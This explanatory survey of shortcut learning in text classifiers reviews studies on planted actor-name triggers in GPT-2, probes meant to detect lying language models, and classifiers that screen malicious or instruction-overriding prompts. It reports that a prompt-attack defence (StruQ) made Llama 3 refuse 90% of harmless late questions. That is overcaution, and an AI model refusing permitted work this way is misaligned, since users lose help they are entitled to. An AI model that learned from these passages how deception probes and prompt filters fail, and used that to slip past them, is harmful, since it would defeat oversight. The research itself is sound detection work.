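A topic can become a cue without any inserted text. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) used four datasets of reviews, covering films, shoes, restaurants and other businesses. ChatGPT labelled which reviews in three of the datasets mentioned a concept such as food, music or colour. People had already labelled the fourth. The researchers strengthened a cue by deleting reviews. For food, they removed every negative review that mentioned it, so that food appeared only in positive reviews in the training data.

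They measured the effect by comparing accuracy on positive and negative reviews:

Bias = (A⁺ − A⁻ with the concept) − (A⁺ − A⁻ without it)

Here A⁺ is accuracy on positive reviews and A⁻ is accuracy on negative ones. Suppose that among reviews that mention food, a model classifies 95% of the positive ones and 85% of the negative ones correctly, and that among reviews that don't, it classifies 90% of each kind correctly. Its bias is then 10 points towards "positive" when a review mentions food. With more than two ratings, the measure averages such differences over all pairs of ratings.

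On CeBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with five ratings, DistilBERT's bias for food rose from −0.7 points when trained on the original data to 14.9 points when trained on the filtered data. Its accuracy on reviews mentioning food fell from 74.1% to 58.1%. Some of that fall may be due to the smaller training set, since accuracy on the other reviews also fell, from 69.5% to 61.2%. On Yelp reviews labelled only positive or negative, the same filtering barely changed the bias for food (3.4 to 3.9 points), and accuracy on reviews mentioning food stayed at about 97%. A topic seems to matter less when the sentiment is easy to identify.

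The researchers then tried to remove cues already in the original data for eight concepts with a bias above one point. Masking the ten words most closely associated with each concept lowered the average bias only from 4.9 to 4.4 points, and the bias for shoe colour rose from 1.4 to 5.9. The masked words included "taupe", "teal" and "champagne" but not "black", because the measure of association favours rare words that seldom occur elsewhere. Masking only ten words is therefore a weak test of this remedy.

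The sentences about countries and cities provide a stronger test. Zhou, Tang and colleagues used 150 countries and 60 cities in training and different ones in the tests. The rest of the sentence was the same for every rating, so only the kind of place, country or city, could reveal the label. BERT still lost 26.9 points, almost the same as it lost with the fixed word "honestly". Augmentation that replaces one country with another, or a phrase with its synonym, will therefore leave this kind of cue in place, because the new words have the same relation to the label.

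Balancing the labels each concept appears with worked better. Zhou, Xu and colleagues deleted reviews until each concept appeared equally with every rating, which lowered the average bias to 3.4 points. They also tried adding reviews instead, by having ChatGPT insert the concept into reviews that had under-represented ratings and did not already mention it, while keeping the sentiment. This left an average bias of 2.7 points, and accuracy on reviews with the concept rose from 79.2% to 80.4%.

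### How an actor's name becomes a label

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and traced their effect inside GPT-2. They replaced names in a few training reviews so that one arbitrarily chosen "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and a "bad" actor only in negative ones. With names planted in 72 training reviews, about 0.3% of the total, replacing the original name with the "bad" actor's lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84.1% to 54.3%. Using the "good" actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 69.9% to 33.4%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every test review that named the actor associated with the opposite label.

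GPT-2 divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each. In every layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and blocks called MLPs process each token's vector separately. The model predicts the label from the last token's vector.

The researchers used path patching to find the components that respond to a name. They ran the model on a positive review with the "bad" actor, and on the same review with a neutral name of the same length and gender. They then repeated the first run, replacing one component's output with its output from the second run, and measured how far this shifted the model's output from one label toward the other. Three attention heads in late layers, which the researchers call Label Heads, had the largest direct effect. The main one was head 2 in layer 11 (written 11.2),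 while 10.10 and 10.6 had smaller effects. The MLPs, especially the first, supplied the information these heads used, but none had a significant direct effect.

The first MLP adds features of the actor to the vector for the name. The Label Heads attend strongly to the name and copy from it a signal that favours one label. GPT-2's vector for a token cannot contain information about later tokens, so this signal is the same regardless of what follows the name. In this sense, the model commits to a label before it has processed the whole text. If a review begins with excitement about an actor and ends with the viewer falling asleep, the signal from the name still favours "positive".

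This pathway explains only part of the effect. When the researchers copied its activity from runs with the "bad" actor's name into runs with a neutral name, accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points. Using the "bad" actor's name itself lowered accuracy by 19.5 points.

Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), a method the researchers built on these findings, looks for such signals in any text. It first selects the heads whose output strongly favours one label, then gives each token i the score

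HTA(i) = Σₕ Aₕ(i) · LD(xᵢWₕ)

Aₕ(i) is head h's attention from the final position to token i. xᵢ is the token's vector as it enters the layer, and Wₕ is the matrix the head uses to transform it. LD is the resulting difference in support for the two labels. A token scores highly if it carries label information and the heads copy much of it. HTA needs one run of the model, whereas LIME, an older method that repeatedly alters the text and observes the output, needed 3,000. Both methods ranked planted names above neutral ones about equally well, but HTA separated their scores more widely. HTA also identified ratings such as "4/10" in review text as a cue, though nobody had planted them.

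Switching off the heads that HTA identified reduced the average loss caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. This repairs a trained model without new data, but it may not work for other cues. The experiments covered only names in film reviews, and in other models later heads have compensated for those that researchers switched off. HTA's scores can also mislead when a model has combined information from a whole sentence in its final full stop, because they then attribute the sentence's effect to the full stop.

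### Searching for cues nobody planted

Real datasets come without a list of cues, and UNMASK, a method by Ravuru and Srivastava, is designed to produce one. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes recurring surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for a negation in the second of two sentences. A second model checks the code and sends faulty versions back for correction.

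The program then searches 5,000 texts for each pattern. A pattern passes if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The program next checks texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the classifier still predicts the associated label unusually often, it may be relying on the pattern.

The last step is the causal test described earlier, which measures whether the prediction changes when a pattern is edited out of a text. GPT-4o makes the edits, and another language model checks that the correct label still applies. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

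This step ruled out a pattern that looked especially suspicious. In MNLI, a first sentence containing "always" or "every" and a second containing "never" or "no" raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on the pair. The researchers used the patterns that passed to retrain the models, balancing each pattern across the labels. The best retraining method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test for reliance on words shared between sentences, from 52.4% to 65.0%.

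UNMASK would miss several of the cues that other researchers planted. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a topic or style is hard to express as a true-or-false check on the text. Replacing words doesn't remove these cues either. GPT-4o's edits may also change more than the pattern being tested. When a text contains several patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each.

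### Whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts

Most text classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they estimate the probability of a label given the text, p(y|x). A generative classifier estimates the probability of the text given each label, p(x|y), and chooses the label that best accounts for the text. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built one by training a language model on texts with a label token at the start. To classify a new text, they ran the model once with each label and chose the label under which the text was most probable:

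log p(x|y) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

They argue that this avoids the problem described earlier, in which one easy cue leaves little gradient for learning anything else. A generative model has to predict every word, so it keeps learning from the rest of the text.

Li and colleagues tested this on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not, in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people correlate with toxicity. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and group where the model is least accurate. Their generative classifier scored 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for an ordinary discriminative one. A discriminative classifier with the same architecture and number of parameters as the generative one scored 35.7%.

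Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite on artificial numerical data in which a misleading feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. Of two networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters), the discriminative one did better overall and on the worst group, and the same held for a pair of small transformers. Their explanation is that a generative model learns the misleading feature as part of what a typical example of each label looks like, so it gives an example without that feature a low probability under its correct label.

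Their tests on text support the same conclusion, but the models compared have different architectures. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite film-review sentences in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English, using slang for 90% of the positive sentences and Shakespearean English for 90% of the negative ones. On a test set with randomly assigned styles, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and almost zero for a generative GPT-2.

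Both groups also trained a language model on the text followed by the label. This model learns to predict the words too, but it classifies by predicting the label at the end. The results on CivilComments conflict directly:

| Classifier | Li and colleagues, worst group (overall) | Kasa and colleagues, worst group (overall) |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 35.7% (91.4%) | 42.2% (91.9%) |
| Text first, then label | 35.4% (91.7%) | 54.0% (92.1%) |
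| Label first, then text (generative) | 61.4% (79.8%) | 36.7% (90.0%) |

(The figures from Kasa and colleagues are for their largest models trained from scratch, with BERT's architecture as the discriminative one.)

The conflict may stem partly from how the two studies chose among trained models. Li and colleagues used an accuracy that gives both labels equal weight, while Kasa and colleagues used a score dominated by the far more common non-toxic comments. A model that flags more comments as toxic will do better on toxic comments about minorities and worse overall. The generative classifier of Li and colleagues lost almost 12 points of overall accuracy, so part of its advantage may come from flagging more comments. The smallest generative model of Kasa and colleagues had a worst-group accuracy of zero, which they describe as complete failure on the hardest group, but its scores match those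 of a model that calls every comment non-toxic and so has learned no shortcut from the groups mentioned.

In simulations by Li and colleagues, a generative classifier ignored the misleading feature when the intended feature was very reliable, but did worse than a discriminative classifier when the intended feature was noisier. So for text, switching to a generative classifier may not be an adequate substitute for removing the cue from the data.

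### The word "deceptive" in the training data of lie detectors

Some researchers plant a near-perfect label cue to create labelled examples. This is common in work on detecting lies by language models. The detectors are usually linear probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. To train one, researchers often use the same true statement twice, once after a system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that asks for honesty and once after one that asks for deception, and label each copy according to its prompt.

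Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used 306 true facts in this way. They excluded the system prompt from the probe's input because it contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", and a probe could separate the two sets by recognising that word. The probe reads only the model's reply, which breaks off five words before the end of the fact so that the reply could still turn out true or false. In their example, the probe reads 7 of 56 tokens.

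The words the probe reads are then identical for both labels, but the prompt still affects the activations for those words. Researchers intend this because they hope the difference in activations represents an intention to deceive, but it could equally represent anything else that differs between the two prompts. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They conclude that the probes respond to deceptive intent and that different kinds of deception need different probes. Another 2026 paper titled *Position*, this one on research into misaligned models, reports that existing probes often flag sarcasm, games of giving wrong answers and recitals of a deceptive line, none of which involves an intention to deceive.

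von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier types of detector on models playing people with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a phrenologist. Their 8,916 responses pair a correct answer given as an ordinary assistant with a false answer given in the role. The system prompt alone predicts the label in this dataset too, so the researchers made a second version in which both answers follow the role-play prompt. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance of ranking a random true answer above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing.

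A correct answer under the role-play prompt is also less probable and violates the instructions. The researchers therefore built separate tests for these and other possible cues. In the compliance test, a model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, and the wrong answer, 11, in square ones. A detector that responds to obedience will rate the wrong answer as more truthful.

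| How the detector's training data differ between labels | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instruction to be honest or deceptive, then the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True or false statement in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True or false reply to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
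| New detector of von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

(Results for Llama 3.3 70B. The table omits some of the earlier detectors.)

The two detectors trained on opposing instructions fell below chance once both answers had the same prompt. The two whose training prompts did not reveal the label hardly changed, but they failed the compliance test just as badly. True answers in their training data were presumably also the ones a model would give when following its usual instructions, which left the detectors another cue after the one in the prompt was removed.

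The new detector's training data combine simple true and false statements with questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. The true answers to these questions are disobedient and improbable, so the detector cannot use obedience or probability as a substitute for truth. Its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove that cue, but they had not trained it on the role-play answers. Other cues probably remain. With the model Gemma 4 31B, the detector based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the tests for probability, the role's beliefs and compliance, but only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a role-play prompt.

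## News articles and attack prompts recognised by their source

Developers often collect the examples for each label from a different source, such as real news from a news agency and fake news from disreputable websites. Any difference between the sources then becomes a label cue, including house style, formatting and choice of topics. Such cues can arise unintentionally and need not depend on any particular word. Two audits from 2026 measured their effect, one on a fake-news dataset and one on classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models.

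### A fake-news dataset with one source for real news

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular collection of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake articles. All the real articles came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers routinely have an F1 above 0.98 on this collection, although establishing whether a report is true usually requires outside evidence.

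Each article has a subject field. The real articles are filed under "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and the fake ones under six other subjects, so a classifier given only this field had an F1 of 1.000. The agency's name in the text is also a cue, appearing in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The collection also contains 6,251 duplicates, and under a random split 19.4% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training data.

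Verma measured the effect of the giveaways in the text with logistic regression.

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Titles and articles, unchanged | 0.9935 |
| Agency's name removed | 0.9886 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Both removed | 0.9814 |

None of these classifiers saw the subject field, which is a perfect cue, yet the first still had an F1 of 0.9935. Removing the other two cues lowered the score by only 1.2 points because the rest of the text also indicates the source. "Said" and the names of weekdays are typical of agency reports, while "video", "featured" and "Getty" (a photo agency) are typical of the websites.

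Verma then deleted the words that logistic regression weighted most heavily. F1 fell to 0.976 without the top ten words, 0.960 without the top hundred and 0.926 without the top thousand. A classifier can lose this many cues and still do well if enough weak ones remain. If a text contains 101 independent cues, each pointing to the correct label 60% of the time, a majority vote among them will be right about 98% of the time. With only 51 of the cues, the vote will still be right about 93% of the time. Real words are neither independent nor equally informative, but many weak signs of a source can add up in the same way.

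The signs are also easy to learn. With 543 training articles, 2% of the usual number, the classifier had an F1 of 0.933. With titles alone, it had 0.927.

### Separating new errors from new proportions

Verma trained the classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others to see whether they would work on new topics. The real articles were about US politics in training and world news in testing. The fake articles also came from different subjects, which reduced their share of the test set from 46.1% to 11.9%. This smaller share alone lowers F1, as with the schizophrenia posts in the Reddit audit.

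| Best linear classifier | Random split | Topic split |
|---|---|---|
| Fake articles detected | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| Real articles wrongly flagged | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| F1 | 0.991 | 0.807 |
| F1 with 46.1% fake articles | 0.991 | 0.943 |

(The 5.5% follows from the published precision, recall and class sizes.)

The topic test had about 1,310 fake articles and 9,710 real ones. The classifier found about 1,250 of the fakes but also flagged about 530 real articles, or 5.5%. To restore the original proportions, Verma kept all the fakes and repeatedly drew random samples of about 1,530 real articles. At the same error rate, a sample gives about 84 false alarms, and F1 rises to 0.943. The changed proportions therefore account for 13.6 points of the 18.4-point drop in F1, and additional errors account for the other 4.8.

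Some of these errors occurred because the classifier's threshold for calling an article fake did not suit the new topics. The best threshold would have raised F1 on the unadjusted topic test from 0.807 to 0.889, but finding it requires labelled articles on those topics.

Verma also reports a 5.2-point fall in average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. Verma treats this fall as a pure loss of discrimination, but average precision also depends on the class proportions. A random ranking would score about 0.46 on the first test set and 0.12 on the second. AUROC, which does not depend on class proportions, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.987.

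The test was also easy in one respect, because the real articles still came from Reuters and kept its style. A split by date was even easier. After Verma restored the proportions, F1 was 0.991, the same as with a random split. A split by publisher would be more informative, but the dataset does not include the publishers of the fake articles.

### Larger models and the same cue

DistilBERT did better than the linear classifier on the random split, with an F1 of 0.9993. On the topic split, its F1 was 0.689 even with the original proportions, compared with 0.943 for the linear classifier. It caught 99.9% of the fake articles but also flagged about 77% of the real ones. Its AUROC was also lower (0.965 against 0.987), and its average precision was below the linear classifier's in all five training runs. The drop did not show in the validation score, which was 0.9995, because Verma had to draw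 the validation articles from the training topics.

Verma's explanation is that no publisher in the training data has both real and fake articles, so a model can reach the same loss by recognising publishers as by judging truth. DistilBERT can represent meaning better than a list of word weights, but it can also represent a source's habits more precisely, and the source is easier to learn. For example, it may have learned to accept only the agency's reports on US politics as real.

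Differences in the input may also have contributed. Verma removed punctuation and digits from the linear classifier's text but kept them for DistilBERT, and argues that this could only have helped DistilBERT. But punctuation is part of a publisher's style, so it could have given DistilBERT more cues that failed on new topics.

A larger model does not always perform worse than a smaller one. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) compared a random split with one that put all of a news site's articles in either the training set or the test set.

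| Model and input | Random split | Split by site |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, titles | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, titles | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| RoBERTa, titles and articles | 96.9% | 80.4% |

RoBERTa lost more accuracy than logistic regression but remained ahead on new sites. Its accuracy with full articles ranged from below 60% to above 90%, depending on which sites the researchers held out. They also shuffled the labels among the sites, so that "reliable" and "unreliable" no longer indicated reliability. On a random split, RoBERTa still predicted 95.0% of these labels correctly, which it could only do by recognising the sites.

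Larger models generally lost less in the experiments with planted cues, so the effect of size varies. A larger model can learn more of whatever predicts the label in training, both useful evidence and cues specific to the source. Whether it does better than a smaller model on new sources depends on how much of each it learned.

Training on more publishers makes the sources harder to memorise. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) introduced a dataset of 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, with publishers' names masked and duplicates removed. The paper scored a model by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The model scored 0.48 on publishers in the training data and 0.37 on new ones. When the training data contained no right-leaning publishers, the score fell from 0.56 on publishers in the training data to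 0.19 on right-leaning ones. Even with many publishers, the training data therefore needs to include the kinds the model will be used on.

### Testing on short political statements

Verma then trained the classifiers on the whole collection and tested them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.540, the best linear classifier 0.562 and DistilBERT 0.569, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. None of the classifiers matched the 56.4% accuracy of always answering "real".

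The classifiers had not learned a general way to recognise falsehoods, but the test does not isolate the effect of the source. LIAR's statements average 18 words and the articles 415, so length and format changed as well. Short statements may also contain few signs of whether they are true, so even a classifier trained on them might perform poorly. Full articles from other publishers would make a better test.

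### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A similar problem affects classifiers that screen prompts before a language model acts on them. They are meant to flag requests for harmful content and text that tries to override the model's instructions. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested such classifiers, mostly linear probes on the language model's activations, on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets.

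Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe that recognises one of these datasets knows the label. Ordinary cross-validation does not penalise this. It divides the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset appears on both sides. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, a strict form of source-disjoint split. For datasets D₁, …, D_K,

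LODOᵢ = the score on Dᵢ of a classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ

Holding out each dataset in turn requires one classifier per dataset, tested on the dataset missing from its training data. Fomin merged two datasets because they had the same purpose and instructions, which left 17 to hold out.

| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave one dataset out | Reported gap (points) |
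|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded scores for the last model would give a gap of 16.9.)

For Llama, the chance of ranking a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Some of this increase may come from how Fomin combined the results, because the overall AUROC compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a probe can give all the prompts in an unfamiliar dataset unusually high or low scores. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. But AUROCs within individual datasets that had both labels also varied, from 0.655 to 0.994.

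The effect on harmless text is clearest in a collection of company e-mails from Enron. A probe trained partly on these e-mails wrongly flagged 0.8% of a separate sample from the same collection. When trained without any of them, it flagged 17.4%. Fomin also found an average gap of 12.5 points in five datasets that contain both labels, so single-label datasets do not account for the whole problem.

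A classifier trained to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The malicious-prompt probes could therefore have used a prompt's source as a cue, but this result does not prove that they did, since the datasets also differ in the prompts' purpose.

Leave-one-dataset-out scores can still be too high if the remaining datasets resemble the held-out one. Two of the datasets consist of direct requests for harmful content. The probes detected 71.1% of these prompts when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when both were held out.

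### How much of a coefficient survives

Fomin also looked for features of the activations that depended on a single dataset. This analysis used a sparse autoencoder, which converts activations into a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once, so that researchers can interpret them more easily. A linear probe gives each feature j a coefficient wⱼ. Let wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be its coefficient after training without dataset i. The feature's retention is

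rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

The minimum picks out the dataset whose removal shrinks the coefficient most. Here is an invented example with three datasets:

| Feature | Coefficient, all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 2.0 = 0.03 |

Feature 1 predicts the label in much the same way whichever dataset is left out. Feature 2 gets almost all its weight from dataset C. Fomin found a real feature like feature 2. It was active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, but it kept only 3% of its coefficient when one dataset was left out. Comparing how often it was active for each label would not have exposed its dependence on that dataset.

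Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this definition, 28% of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts for Llama, and 44% were for Gemma. The share for Llama depends heavily on the cut-off, and would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut in the sense used here. A feature that correctly detects a certain type of malicious prompt will also lose its weight when the only dataset containing that type is removed. A misleading feature that several datasets share can have high retention, because the other datasets still contain it when any one is removed.

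Removing the 14 flagged features for Llama only lowered the average AUROC on datasets with both labels from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap. As with Verma's deleted words, other features seem to carry much of the same information.

### Remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies and measured the change in overall accuracy on held-out datasets, which was about 82% for Llama without them.

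| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Train the model so that a second classifier cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance the labels within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set 22 low-retention features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

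Removing the directions that identify the dataset did the most harm overall, although it raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset while lowering it by 34.4 on another. Removing 16 random directions changed overall accuracy by only 0.02 points. The information that identifies a dataset therefore overlaps with the information that identifies malicious prompts, so removing the former also removes some of the latter. These experiments did not try every setting, and a better version of one of the remedies might still help.

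In a follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short classification instruction before reading the activations. This raised AUROC on held-out datasets by up to about 4 points, but they do not claim to have closed the gap.

### Harmless prompts in familiar phrasing

The gap can be much larger when the training data come from fewer sources. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. One probe, on Llama 3.1 70B, scored 99.6% on such prompts but recognised only 13.0% of the malicious prompts in another dataset. A naive Bayes classifier using only words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on new prompts from the training datasets, so high scores there do not require understanding harm.

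Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammatical structure. The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. Accuracy recovered when GPT-4o also paraphrased the prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, it rose from 20.6% to 96.0%. The harmless training prompts in this comparison came from Alpaca, a dataset largely written by an earlier language model, so the paraphrases may have gained the style of the harmless class as well as lost the phrasing of the malicious one.

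In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found similar errors in language models given extra training to resist malicious instructions. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Before the extra training, Llama 3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4.0% of the second. After training with a defence called StruQ, it refused 6.0% of the first and 90.0% of the second. Attacks in the training data often come late in a prompt, so a late position had become a cue for refusal.

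Wording also had an effect, though a smaller one than a simple comparison of rejection rates suggests. A commercial filter called LakeraGuard rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of a separate set of harmless prompts containing words associated with attacks. It still rejected 47.7% of the second set after the researchers deleted those words, so most of the difference between the two sets must have come from something else in the prompts. Deleting the words had a larger effect on another filter, ProtectAI v2, whose rejection rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%.

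Li and colleagues also report that the defended models did worse on academic topics missing from the defence data. Llama 3's average accuracy on three sets of questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ. This is weak evidence that unfamiliar topics caused the drop, because the researchers did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. For three of the four defended models, the published average also matches the result of the two-question test. Refusals due to position could therefore explain much of the loss.

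### Augmentation when each label has its own source

Masking names and removing duplicates improves a dataset but barely weakens the cue when each label comes from its own source. Augmentation that keeps most of the wording has the same limitation. Swapping an item in a Reuters article produces another article in Reuters style, still labelled real, and many such copies give a model more examples linking that style to the label.

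The training data lacks texts in the same style with the other label. Verma suggests collecting an outlet's retracted or corrected articles alongside its other reports. For prompts, developers could add texts like the harmless versions Wang and colleagues made. Li and colleagues propose harmless examples that resemble attacks, but note that the effect on detecting real attacks is unclear.

As with the altered Reddit posts, editing the texts of only one label can introduce a new cue. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that in datasets where people made fake articles by editing real ones, a classifier can learn to distinguish the editors' style from the original writers'. Editing the texts of both labels in the same way avoids this cue, but a classifier may still recognise the original sources. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*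 (2024), a classifier distinguished two large collections of web text with 87.4% accuracy, and with 83.2% after a language model had rewritten both sentence by sentence.

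## Stance and inference: predicting the label from half of the input

Stance detection and natural language inference are widely studied tasks in which the input has two parts and the label depends on how they relate. In stance detection, a classifier decides whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a named target, such as a politician, a policy or a claim. Stance can differ from tone. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which sounds negative but supports the policy. In natural language inference, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch".

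Changing either part of the input can change the correct answer, so a classifier that gets only one part should do little better than guessing. Partial-input baselines test this, and on many datasets they have done far better than guessing.

### Stance classifiers that never saw the target

Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021), in *tWT–WT*, trained BERT on WT–WT, a set of 51,284 examples of tweets about four healthcare mergers and one entertainment merger. Each example is labeled support (the deal looks likely), refute, comment or unrelated. One classifier received the tweet and the merger's name, and the other received only the tweet. When trained on three healthcare mergers and tested on the fourth, both averaged an F1 of 0.720 across the four, close to the 0.736 of human experts. The merger's name helped only on the entertainment merger, where it raised F1 from 0.347 to 0.433.

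The tweets' wording explains much of this. "Approves" is typical of tweets labeled support and "blocks" of those labeled refute, whichever companies are involved. Only 2% of the tweets had labels for more than one merger. One of them called the Aetna–Humana deal probable and the Anthem–Cigna deal unlikely, so its label depended on the target. For nearly all the others, nothing in the dataset required a classifier to use the target. Sentiment was also a cue, but supporting tweets were, oddly, more negative than refuting ones, averaging 0.24 versus 0.66 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

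Kaushal and colleagues found similar results on five other Twitter datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy, tweet only | Accuracy, tweet and target | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2016 (various topics) | 70.8% | 73.8% | 57.2% |
| M-T (pairs of politicians) | 67.5% | 69.1% | 41.9% |
| RumourEval 2017 | 78.3% | 76.9% | 74.2% |
| RumourEval 2019 | 84.0% | 83.6% | 80.8% |
| Encryption debate | 91.6% | 90.7% | 86.3% |

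The first two rows are the most informative because in the other three datasets, one label is so common that high accuracy means little. The encryption dataset has only one target, so leaving it out removes no information. *Stanceformer* (2024) also reports that hiding the target in SemEval 2016 lowered performance only slightly, by 1.19% for BERT and 1.6% for BERTweet, a version trained on tweets.

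The researchers then changed WT–WT so that the same tweet occurred with different labels. They added a negated version of each merger, which swaps the support and refute labels. They also paired tweets about one merger with a different merger and labelled these pairs unrelated. After retraining on the new data, the tweet-only classifier had an F1 of 0.264, close to the 0.222 of random guessing, while the classifier that saw the target scored 0.510. BERT could therefore learn to use the target once the data required it. However, about half of the new pairs are unrelated, and some of BERT's score may come from the easier skill of checking whether the tweet names the companies, which is enough to recognise many of these pairs.

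### Replies that show their stance on their own

A high score without the target doesn't always mean the data is flawed. *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (Li and Scarton, 2023) studies replies to tweets that spread rumours, with each reply labelled support, deny, query or comment. The target is the rumour in the source tweet. Two annotators read replies without the source tweet, judged whether they needed it and guessed the stance. The researchers counted a reply as dependent on the source if a guess was wrong.

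In the test set, the stance of 72% of the denials was clear without the source tweet, compared with 30% of the queries and 13% of the supporting replies. The annotators agreed on 72.5% of the replies, so these percentages are approximate. Someone who answers "Fake news" is denying the rumour, whatever it is. Such wording is real evidence of the label in this task and would remain so on new rumours.

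It can still keep a classifier from learning to use the target. Li and Scarton scored classifiers by a weighted F2, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to recall. Their version also gives more weight to the support and deny classes.

| BERTweet's input | All replies | Stance clear from the reply | Source tweet needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 0.477 | 0.749 | 0.346 |
| Reply and source tweet | 0.435 | 0.635 | 0.329 |

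The source tweet did not help the classifier even on source-dependent replies, which people needed the source to label. When Li and Scarton replaced the source with a blank, 69.9% of the classifier's predictions for source-dependent denials stayed the same. When they substituted a tweet about another rumour, 82.9% did. Fewer predictions for supporting replies stayed the same, 40.3% with the blank and 54.1% with the other tweet. Li and Scarton improved the results by giving less weight in training to replies that the reply-only classifier already got right, and by combining that classifier with one designed to compare the two tweets. This raised the score on source-dependent replies to 0.396.

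### Hypotheses that give away the label

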